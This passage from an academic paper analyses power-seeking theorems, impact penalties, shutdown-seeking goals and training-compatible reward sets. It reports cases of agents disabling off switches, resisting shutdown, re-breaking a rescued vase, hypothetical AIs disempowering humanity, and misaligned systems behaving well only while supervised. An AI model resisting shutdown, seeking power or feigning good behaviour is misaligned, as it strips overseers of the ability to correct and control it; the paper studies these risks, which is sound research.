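Tarsney thinks that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank the options exactly. A ranking that covers every pair of options would help, but Tarsney's proposition 5 shows that no such ranking is both weakly convergent and strictly convergent wherever it places one tree above another. This result applies, for instance, to a ranking that takes the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averages these over all the sets.

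With three outcomes, his proof compares two positions, which we can call the shield and the boost. In the shield, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the boost, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5 and gets each of the other two with probability 1/5.

| Utilities, in any order | Shield | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 8 |
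| 10, 5, 0 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 6 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the shield, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost. A random draw can treat all outcomes alike and still be almost certain to produce the first kind of agent, or almost certain to produce the second. So whichever position a ranking places higher, some permissible draw will make the agent more likely to choose the other.

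We also draw a more encouraging consequence for supervaluation from the table. Rearranging the utilities in any row makes no difference, because relabelling the outcomes leaves both positions unchanged. If U consists of every arrangement of 10, 10 and 0, it is supertrue that the agent chooses the shield, even though U is permutation-closed and nothing settles which outcome the agent wants to avoid. The previous section's negative result doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the agent could secure any outcome. When options are symmetrical in this way, an observer can predict the agent's choice from how its utilities are spread, without knowing which outcomes have them.

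### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney argues that the incompleteness of these rankings matters less for agents that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can attain every possible lottery, so by inclusion its position is at least as good as any other under every goal. By interiority, its position is strictly better under every non-constant goal than any position in which the agent can't guarantee anything.

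Absolute power is probably unattainable, but nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. Suppose an agent could give any outcome it chose a probability of at least 0.99, and its utilities are scaled so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The agent can then achieve an expected utility of at least 0.99, and no position offers more than 1. So whatever the agent's goal, nearly absolute power is at most 0.01 worse than any alternative, before counting what the agent gives up to get it.

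Tarsney expects most agents to find absolute power tempting unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. An agent that ranks being off first and can switch itself off already has the best prospects possible. A permutation-closed U always contains a function that ranks being off first or tied for first. So if an agent can already switch itself off, it is never supertrue under such a U that seeking absolute power is its only optimal choice. Tarsney's prediction is much stronger for an agent that can currently secure very little, because it would have something to gain even if its goals were easy to satisfy.

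Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Trying to gain power in such a world is risky and can rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life, so he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do there.

Several agents can have absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, at the same time. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other toppings that one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent can then be sure of getting its way only if the others are unable to stop it.

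## Goals that penalize change or acquisition

In most of the examples so far, the only drawbacks of power have been the risk or effort of getting it. But a reward function can also lower the value of outcomes in which the world has changed or the agent has acquired resources or control. If even one such reward function is admissible, a prediction of power-seeking that would otherwise be supertrue may become indeterminate.

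### A price on each unit of resources

Suppose that an agent can carry out a task in two ways. If it stays small, it holds 1 unit of resources and the task is worth 0.6. If it acquires more, it holds 5 units and the task is worth 0.9. The goal subtracts a penalty w for each unit the agent holds, so acquiring is better when

$$0.9 - 5w > 0.6 - w, \quad \text{that is, when } w < 0.075.$$

The four extra units add 0.3 to the value of the task, or 0.075 each, so they are worth acquiring only if the penalty for each is less than that. If nothing determines the exact weight w, a range of values may be admissible.

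| Admissible weights | Value of staying small | Value of acquiring | "Acquiring is the only optimal choice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.6 to 0.55 | 0.9 to 0.65 | supertrue |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 0.4 | indeterminate |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.4 to −0.1 | superfalse |

All but one of the functions in the first row penalize acquisition, yet acquiring is still optimal under all of them. A goal that penalizes acquisition makes the prediction false only if the penalty outweighs what the agent would gain. In the second row, acquiring is optimal across three-quarters of the range, but the prediction is not supertrue because it fails under a single function, the one with w = 0.1.

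The result also depends on which other options the agent has. Suppose it could also hold 3 units and achieve a task value of 0.8. Holding 5 units is then best for weights below 0.05, holding 3 is best between 0.05 and 0.1, and staying small is best above 0.1. If the admissible weights run from 0 to 0.09, "it holds 5 units" is indeterminate, but "it holds more than 1 unit" is supertrue. Without the 3-unit option, both claims would be indeterminate. So a penalty may change how much an agent acquires without changing whether it acquires anything.

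### Three ways to measure change

Counting units is easy in an example, but it is much harder to say how much an agent has changed the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is its utility from the task, R measures its impact and μ is a weight, like w above. They keep u bounded so that a huge success at the task can't pay for a huge impact. The difficulty is in defining R, because whatever an AI does or doesn't do will move particles around far into the future, and nearly all of these differences are unimportant.

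One of their proposals is to describe each possible world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X is the event that the AI is turned on, and V_w is the list of these facts in world w, then

$$R = \max_{w} \bigl| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \bigr|.$$

Armstrong and Levinstein compare a list of facts about the world with what those facts would be if the AI had never been turned on. To make that alternative possible, they imagine sending the starting signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. They hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without changing at least some of the listed facts. Another proposal is to measure how much evidence a future observer would need to tell that the AI had ever been on. They did not test any of these measures experimentally.

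Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure change by what the agent can still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state s′:

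$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(\mathrm{Reach}(s'; y) - \mathrm{Reach}(s; y),\; 0\bigr).$$

The relative reachability penalty measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states, compared with a baseline. It is multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the task reward. A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, but it would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck, under the simpler penalty, but took a slightly longer path that left the box movable under relative reachability.

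Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, choose a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalize any change in how well the agent could pursue them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best value the agent can get under the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

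$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it.

Surprisingly, five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce careful behaviour in small grid worlds, although none described a box or a vase. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the tests to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. In an AXRP podcast interview, Turner recalled having no formal explanation at first for why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should also preserve the ability to pursue the right one. The search for an explanation led to the power-seeking theorems. The experimental result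 and the theorems both rely on the fact that some changes, such as being shut down, affect an agent's ability to pursue nearly any goal.

### Change the agent causes and change from any source

Whether a goal that penalizes change discourages taking control depends on the baseline. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, it applies to change from any source. If it compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, it applies only to change that the agent causes.

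Suppose weather, accidents and other people will change the world by 8 units if the agent leaves it alone. If the agent takes control, it can limit the total change to 3 units. Let v be the penalty per unit of change, with everything else equal.

| What the goal penalizes | Penalty without control | Penalty with control |
|---|---|---|
| change from any source | 8v | 3v |
| change the agent causes | 0 | at least 5v |

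One world is 8 units from the starting state and the other is 3, so the two must be at least 5 units apart, which gives the 5 in the last cell. A goal that penalizes all change favours control by 5v, while one that penalizes only the agent's own effects disfavours it by at least 5v.

An aversion to change can outweigh an aversion to resources. Suppose that acquiring 5 units in the first example also gives the agent this control, and that the goal penalizes change from any source. Acquiring is then better whenever w is below 0.075 + 1.25v. An agent with w = 0.1 would not have acquired the units without this control, but now it should if v is above 0.02.

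Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its own goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Without a penalty, the agent mostly left the dish alone. With a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agent let the customer eat.

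*RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with penalties, recommends penalizing an agent for what it does, never for what it fails to do. A penalty on change from any source breaks this rule because it also penalizes the agent for changes it fails to prevent.

Penalizing differences from a world where the agent never acted can also lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, keeping it intact counted as a lasting difference. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for AXRP, gave the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

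The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized only once for saving the vase. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the baseline for the same reason. But the baseline can discourage an agent from preventing harm that its own earlier actions would cause. Filan described an agent that opens a door on a windy day. Once the door is open, the wind will break a vase if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for closing the door.

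The instruction "don't change much" doesn't specify which baseline to use. If all three baselines are admissible for an agent with this goal, then the goal doesn't determine whether the agent leaves the sushi alone or whether it leaves the vase off the belt.

A small impact from each agent also doesn't guarantee a small impact overall. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and two AIs, each of which calculates one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser. Each AI is penalized only for the impact it would have if the other were off. In that case the laser would miss, so the AI's answer would change almost nothing. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get useful work out of low-impact AIs, but warn that a series of such AIs might do great harm together.

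### Penalizing goals and off switches

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off. If it hides, it can still pursue its auxiliary goals, so hiding increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty that counted only losses would not apply to hiding.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty in five grid worlds. An agent passed if it avoided pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet that was moving toward a person.

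| Penalty | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| attainable utility preservation | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

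They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also uses the stepwise baseline and counts gains. Krakovna and colleagues got a different result for the starting-state baseline, which kept their agents from disabling the switch. They confirmed that penalizing losses alone fails with the inaction baseline, but noted that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making improvements people want.

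The version that passed all five tests had to look several steps ahead. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. In a simple comparison at the first step, doing nothing looks almost harmless because the agent could still disable the switch at the second. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1 for an auxiliary goal that gives 1 for each step of staying on. Comparing permanent operation with actual shutdown raises the penalty to about 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the tests' discount rate of 0.996. Versions without this longer comparison disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

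We can apply the same idea to the agent that chooses between off, cherry and apple. We use one auxiliary goal for each outcome, worth 1 if the agent can still reach that outcome and 0 if it can't, and leave out the scaling. If doing nothing keeps the agent at the starting point, going left puts both fruits out of reach, for a penalty of 2. Going right puts the off state out of reach, and choosing one fruit rules out the other, for a total penalty of 2 as well. The penalty therefore doesn't favour either direction, and if it is heavy enough, the agent should stay where it is.

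Now suppose the agent will be switched off unless it acts. Going left then has the same result as doing nothing, so the penalty is 0. Going right loses access to the off state and gains access to two fruits, for a penalty of 3, and choosing a fruit adds 1 more. The same formula now strongly favours the off state. It discourages an agent from resisting a shutdown that is already under way, but it doesn't encourage the agent to shut itself down. Turner and colleagues intended this combination.

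Some penalties on power may even favour resisting shutdown, because they apply to the power that others have over the agent. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that penalizes an agent according to how much worse it would do if a teammate turned against it for one step. The method is for cooperative teams, but anyone who can switch an agent off has a great deal of this kind of power, so an agent with this form of goal could benefit from putting the off switch out of reach.

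Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. This goal needs no baseline, because it doesn't compare the world with anything. In its simplest form it assigns 1 to off and 0 to everything else, a reward function already discussed as an exception to the theorems. To get useful work from the AI, its designers would put the off button out of its reach, for example in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and offer access in return for completed tasks. If the AI learned to break codes, it would open the safe and switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson give philosophical arguments for the proposal but no experiments.

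This goal clearly discourages power-seeking if the AI can reach the shutdown button, but if it can't, gaining power may help it do so. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a similar proposal and notes that such an agent might accumulate power while it cannot shut itself down, possibly to gain that ability. He proposes ensuring that any dangerous capability also gives the agent a quick way to reach the button.

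Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that disempowers humanity first so that nobody can interfere with its shutdown. They reply that the attempt might fail and leave the AI running, so a direct attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. Suppose that a direct attempt gives the AI a 90 per cent chance of being shut down, and that having control would give it a 95 per cent chance. If the AI will never be shut down after a failed attempt at control, seeking control is worthwhile only if it is at least about 95 per cent likely to succeed. The reply is therefore convincing for an AI that people can easily stop, but less so for one that would almost certainly gain control.

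Training could also produce a slightly different goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

### How heavy a penalty still allows useful work?

Engineers who want a penalty to restrain an agent must choose the penalty's weight, w. In the resource example, if doing nothing is worth 0, the agent acquires resources when w is below 0.075, stays small when w is between 0.075 and 0.6, and does nothing when w is above 0.6. The agent is both useful and restrained across the wide middle range.

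Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no such range. They consider starting with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The first thing it does might already be dangerous. This would happen in the example if staying small achieved a task value of only 0.1. Acquiring would then be optimal for every weight below 0.18 and doing nothing would be optimal for every weight above it, so the agent would not stay small at any weight.

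In attainable utility preservation, the corresponding limit is λ = 1. In most of the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, which reduced a task reward of 1 to 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove for a related penalty that, under mild conditions, any sufficiently large penalty weight makes the agent take only the baseline action. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact strictly above the task, so success at the task can't make up for a greater impact.

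Training with a penalty has similar trade-offs. According to *RLVP*, agents trained with a penalty but no task reward ended up doing nothing useful in every run. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a milder effect in language-model agents that did favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A side-effect penalty reduced the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

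Turner told AXRP that, even if engineers could build a reliable dial for impact, competition would push companies to turn it up too far. In the resource example, companies would choose ever lower values of w. Once every admissible weight was below 0.075, acquiring would be supertrue again, even though each agent would still have a penalty.

### Acquired but unused

Goals that penalize change or acquisition also violate the inclusion condition, which requires that an agent with more options can still get any outcome it could have had with fewer. An agent that has acquired 5 units can still do the task with 1 and leave the other 4 unused. If only the task counts, this is worth 0.6, the same as if it had never acquired the extra units, so inclusion holds. If the goal also subtracts w for each unit acquired, this is worth 0.6 − 5w, which is 4w less than acquiring only the 1 unit it needed. Inclusion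 then fails because having unused units is a different outcome from never having acquired them, and the agent can't reach the second outcome after acquiring them.

Giving the extra units back would restore inclusion if the goal depended only on what the agent held at the end, but not if it depended on what the agent had ever held. Attainable utility preservation would penalize the agent twice, once for gaining abilities when it acquired the units and again for losing those abilities when it gave the units back.

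Interiority, the stronger condition, gives only limited protection against such penalties. The fruit-buying robot from the previous section gains 0.7 times the difference between its highest and average utilities by staying on. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the gain is 3.5, so the robot should stay on even if its goal subtracts 1 for doing so. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the gain is only 0.35, so the same penalty means it should let itself be switched off. However small the penalty, it will outweigh the gain for some robots that care very little about which fruit they buy. The prediction can still be supertrue if every admissible function has a large enough gain, but an observer can no longer tell this from the decision tree alone.

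### Are penalizing goals contrived?

One objection is that goals like these are too artificial to be serious counterexamples. Explaining the power-seeking theorems, Thorstad writes that it takes "a very particular reward function" to make an agent shut itself down. Rewards assigned to outcomes at random would rarely fall neatly with each added unit of resources. Tarsney adds that, if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power seems no more likely than an attraction to it. He therefore suggests that preferences against power may leave the weaker kinds of instrumental convergence intact.

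Both points concern how common penalizing goals are, so they support claims about most reward functions but not claims about all of them. Suppose w can range from −0.1 to 0.1, where a negative weight means the agent values resources for their own sake. Acquiring is better in seven-eighths of this range. But if the whole range is admissible, the prediction that the agent acquires is still indeterminate, because the functions that favour resources do not cancel the ones that penalize them.

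These formulas are artificial. Nobody's goals mention random auxiliary rewards or the air pressure in Dhaka, and *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that researchers still face many problems even in defining low impact. But the formulas are meant to capture ordinary limits on what a task should change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a person who asks for an omelette expects the cook to break eggs, but a person who asks for something from across the room doesn't expect a broken vase. Someone restoring a painting wants to remove the dirt and change as little else as possible. We can refute a unanimity claim without an exact theory of such limits. In the resource example, one admissible goal with a penalty of more than 0.075 per unit is enough.

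However, many ordinary scruples limit how people acquire things rather than how much they acquire. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, but he could consistently accept a pay rise. His scruples rule out the prediction that he will rob the bank, but not the prediction that he will accept honestly offered money. Ruling out the second prediction requires an aversion to having the money at all. Some people have aversions of this kind, such as a monk who has taken a vow of poverty or an employee who turns down a promotion because she doesn't want authority over her friends. These aversions are less common than scruples about theft. The charge of contrivance is therefore weak when the prediction is that an agent will use a particular means, and stronger when the prediction is that it will gain resources in one way or another.

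An artificial agent may also lack the limits that people take for granted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the requested goal. An agent can thus do what someone asked while ignoring limits that the person would have thought obvious, so we can't infer that a given agent's goal includes such limits just because human goals commonly do.

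## Which reward functions are admissible

A prediction can be supertrue for one admissible set and superfalse for another, so we need a way to decide which reward functions belong in the set. Suppose an agent spent all its training at the fork between the two fruits and always took the cherry. Its operators now put it at the starting point, where for the first time it has the option to switch itself off. The table compares four ways of choosing the set U for this agent and lists rewards in the order off, cherry, apple.

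| A reward function is admissible if | Members of U | "It goes right" |
|---|---|---|
| it is a reward function at all | any three numbers | indeterminate |
| it is some arrangement of 10, 5 and 0 | all six arrangements | indeterminate (4 to 2) |
| it also fits the agent's past choices | (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0), (0, 10, 5) | indeterminate (2 to 1) |
| it also belongs to a good interpretation of the agent | (5, 10, 0), (0, 10, 5) | supertrue |

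The last row assumes that the agent's design and its behaviour elsewhere suggest that it is a fruit-picker with no special interest in being off. If its designers had built it to switch off whenever it had no orders, a good interpretation might admit only (10, 5, 0), and "it goes right" would be superfalse.

If every reward function is admissible, no fact about the agent constrains its goal, and the agent seems to have no goal rather than an indeterminate one. A permutation-closed set, such as the six arrangements, fits an agent whose goal has a known form but no known content. We might know, for example, that it has one favourite outcome and doesn't care about the rest, while nothing settles which outcome that is. The admissible set for a real agent will usually not be permutation-closed, because almost anything we learn about what an agent wants, even that it prefers cherries to apples,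 rules out some functions without ruling out all their permutations.

### Orbits inside a restricted set

Turner and Tadepalli allow for sets of this kind. If Θ is the set under consideration and S_d contains all permutations of the d outcomes, they define

$$\mathrm{Orbit}_{\Theta}(\theta) = (S_d \cdot \theta) \cap \Theta,$$

so the orbit inside Θ contains only those permuted variants of θ that are also in Θ. Theorem 3.6 doesn't need Θ to be permutation-closed. Its condition 2 requires only that the n chosen permutations keep functions that favour the smaller set of outcomes inside Θ. Functions that favour the larger set don't need any permuted counterparts.

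For the agent that always took the cherry, three arrangements fit its past choices, and only (10, 5, 0) favours off. Swapping off and cherry gives (5, 10, 0), which is admissible. Swapping off and apple gives (0, 5, 10), which is inadmissible because it ranks the apple above the cherry. We can also rotate the rewards, so that the cherry gets off's reward, the apple gets the cherry's and off gets the apple's. This gives (0, 10, 5), which is admissible, so the theorem still applies with a factor of 2.

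Smaller sets show what else can happen.

| Members of U | Does theorem 3.6 apply? | "It goes right" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 5), (0, 5, 10) | yes, trivially | supertrue |
| (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) | yes, with factor 1 | indeterminate |
| (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5) | no | superfalse |
| (10, 5, 0), (0, 9, 4) | no | indeterminate |

If U contains only (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10), the conditions hold trivially because neither function favours off. If it contains only (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), the majority no longer favours going right, and every permutation that puts a fruit first produces a function outside U. If it contains (10, 5, 0) and (0, 9, 4), no permutation turns one into the other because they use different numbers. The theorem still wouldn't apply if we added a thousand more functions like (0, 9, 4), each with its own numbers, even though nearly all of U would then favour going right.

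More generally, we argue that theorem 3.6 can never be the reason a prediction is supertrue, whatever set U we apply it to. If a member of U favours off, the prediction that the agent goes right is not supertrue. If no member favours off, the theorem's conditions hold trivially, and we learned this by checking the members rather than by counting permutations.

### Penalizing goals and their permutations

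Sets of goals that penalize change or acquisition are usually not permutation-closed. In the earlier resource example, staying small is worth 0.6 − w and acquiring is worth 0.9 − 5w, where w is the penalty per unit. Swapping these values doesn't change their sum, 1.5 − 6w, so a swapped function of the same form would need the same w. But the same w gives the original values, so the swapped function is outside the set unless the two values are equal, which happens only at w = 0.075.

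If U contains every weight from 0 to 0.1, every function in U except the tied one is the only member of its orbit in U. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and we have to solve for w, as before, to find the majority that favors acquiring.

Turner later suggested permuting the weights that a goal places on features, instead of the values of its outcomes. He reasoned that people specify goals by observable features, such as points scored, and that nobody would specify most permutations of such a goal's outcome values, because these assign rewards in no describable pattern. In one of his examples, the strategy game StarCraft II, the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If the weights on minerals and gas are 1 and −2, the agent has a reason to gather one of the two resources even after the weights are swapped. But if the weights are −1 and −2, the agent does best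 to get rid of everything, whether or not they are swapped. Every goal in the orbit is then averse to acquisition, so the majority claim fails as well as the unanimity claim.

### What counts as a different outcome

The strength of the theorems depends heavily on the reward function's domain, which is the set of things that rewards attach to. We have to choose this domain before we can permute rewards. Turner compared several domains using a task of 50 steps in which each action flips one of 10,000 pixels on a screen. If the agent flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the screen.

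Suppose rewards depend on the full history of what the agent observes. Dying leaves one possible history, while flipping another pixel leaves 10¹⁹⁶. In each orbit, the functions that favour staying alive therefore outnumber those that favour dying by at least 10¹⁹⁶ to 1. If rewards instead depend on the full history of both actions and observations, this tendency to avoid death no longer holds. A dead agent's actions have no effect, but the model still records them, so there are as many histories after dying as after any other first action. Swapping the two groups of histories turns every function that favours dying into one that favours staying alive, and vice versa, so the functions in each orbit split evenly.

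The fruit example works the same way if the agent presses one of two buttons after its first move. On the right, one button delivers the cherry and the other the apple. On the left, the agent is off and the buttons do nothing. There are three outcomes if only the result counts, and two of them are on the right. If the button presses count too, there are four, two in each direction.

It would be strange for an agent to care which useless button it pressed while it was off, so we might admit only functions that ignore this. Even then, the majority claim depends on how we list the outcomes. If we list off twice, once for each button, (10, 5, 0) becomes (10, 10, 5, 0). The only other arrangement that ignores the useless buttons is (10, 10, 0, 5), and both favour going left. The majority claim therefore fails for this orbit, although it held for every orbit when we listed off once. The agent's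 possible goals are the same in both cases. Unanimity claims don't have this problem, because listing an outcome twice doesn't change which goals are in U.

Thorstad uses a similar redescription as an objection to the theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If its states stand for harmless activities, such as counting sheep, the threat from power-seeking agents would then seem easy to remove. One reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The reply seems right for many agents, but it restricts U to functions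 that assign similar values to the states of Dreamland. Only facts about the agent can justify that restriction, since the layout of the environment doesn't determine what the agent regards as similar.

### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to apply the theorems to a realistic set of reward functions. It assumes that an agent learns a goal during training, and represents that goal as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions were optimal in the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, for example, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

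Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where one action is certain to shut it down and the others are not. Their main assumptions about this situation are:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward.
- The agent never visited the shutdown state in training, and it can't get from the new state to any state that it did visit.
- The agent is patient, meaning that its discount rate γ is close enough to 1.

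The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. These are called recurrent states. Let V be the discounted number of visits that the agent can make to one of them. If shutdown is optimal, then

$$\gamma R(\text{shutdown}) \;\ge\; \gamma V R(\text{recurrent state}).$$

If V is greater than 1 and the two rewards are not both zero, shutdown must have the higher reward. Swapping the rewards gives the higher one to a state that the agent can visit repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new function is still training-compatible, as condition 2 requires. If n recurrent states have a V above 1, at least n/(n + 1) of the functions in each orbit inside the set favour avoiding shutdown, not counting ties. More states qualify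 as the agent becomes more patient.

For example, suppose the agent can go straight to any of five rooms and stay there, and γ = 0.9. Then V is 10 for each room. If shutdown has a reward of 10 and no room has a reward above 0.9, shutting down is optimal. Swapping shutdown's reward with any room's makes shutting down suboptimal, so the guaranteed share is five-sixths.

The step to condition 2 seems to need a further assumption. Suppose a training state has a door to one of the new rooms, and the agent never opened it. A swap that gives this room a high reward could make opening the door the best action in the training state, so the new function would no longer fit what the agent did. This problem doesn't arise if the agent could not have reached the new states from its training states. That is true of CoinRun, where an agent can't move itself to a level with the coin in a different place.

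Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. To get from "most" to "likely", they assume that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Strictly, the set has no uniform distribution, because multiplying all of a function's rewards by any positive number gives another function that fits the training. But their conclusion follows if all the members of an orbit inside the set are equally likely. This assumption gives a probability only if the goal is unknown, not if it is indeterminate.

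The result also fails for some training-compatible goals. We can change any function in the set so that it gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other new state, while keeping its rewards for the training states. On the same assumptions, the changed function fits the training just as well, and shutting down is the only optimal choice under it. We can always build such an exception because the training doesn't constrain the rewards of new states. Krakovna and Kramar can permute those rewards freely for the same reason.

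We can repair the step to unanimity by limiting how much the rewards vary, as we work out here. Suppose that under every admissible function shutdown has a reward of at most c, and that at least one room has a reward of at least ε. Staying on is then strictly better under all of them if

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} > c, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma > 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{c}.$$

With c = 10 and ε = 0.9, any γ above 0.91 is enough. Being compatible with training doesn't guarantee these limits, so we would need other evidence for them. The repair also works only if shutdown gives reward just once. If an agent values every moment of being off, as in the fruit example, it won't be supertrue that the agent stays on, however patient it is.

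We may learn more from training about situations that resemble it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines how fragile good behaviour is in agents that initially don't resist shutdown. But even a long record of good behaviour can fit very different goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and that rewarding this good behaviour would reinforce the misaligned goals. If so, the goals of a system that values human oversight and those of a system that only wants to avoid penalties may both be training-compatible.

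### Turner's later warning

Turner has since rejected this use of his theorems. In his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he jokes that writing the two main papers on power-seeking made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He has two objections that matter here.

One objection, which he also raised in his 2023 note, is that the reward in training is not a goal. This largely doesn't apply to the training-compatible goal set, because the set's definition doesn't require the agent to have learned the reward its developers used.

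His other objection is that we can't tell what training will produce by counting the functions that fit the training data. He quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of sums. Almost all the functions that match those sums give wrong answers to most others, so counting would lead us to expect a network that can't add. But trained networks do generalize to new sums. This undermines the assumption that training draws uniformly from the training-compatible set.

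The example also shows that the training-compatible set is too wide to serve as U. When a network adds correctly on sums it has never seen, its answers rule out the countless functions that agree with addition only on the training sums, so we don't call it indeterminate whether the network is computing one of them. Similarly, an agent's later behavior or internal workings may make a training-compatible reward function inadmissible. It seems best to treat the training-compatible set as an outer limit on U, provided that the agent's actions in training were the best ones for its goal. A prediction that holds under every reward function in the set is then supertrue. If a prediction fails under one of them, we still have to ask whether that function is admissible for this agent.

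Turner's first objection raises a harder problem, because a trained network might be a bundle of habits that no reward function describes well. U would then be empty, so every statement would trivially hold under all its members, and both "it goes right" and "it goes left" would count as supertrue. Supervaluation therefore requires at least one admissible function. This problem may be less serious for systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner's memo sets such systems aside, and in reply to a comment he agreed that training for agency might well produce it, possibly with broad goals.

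### What a good interpretation would exclude

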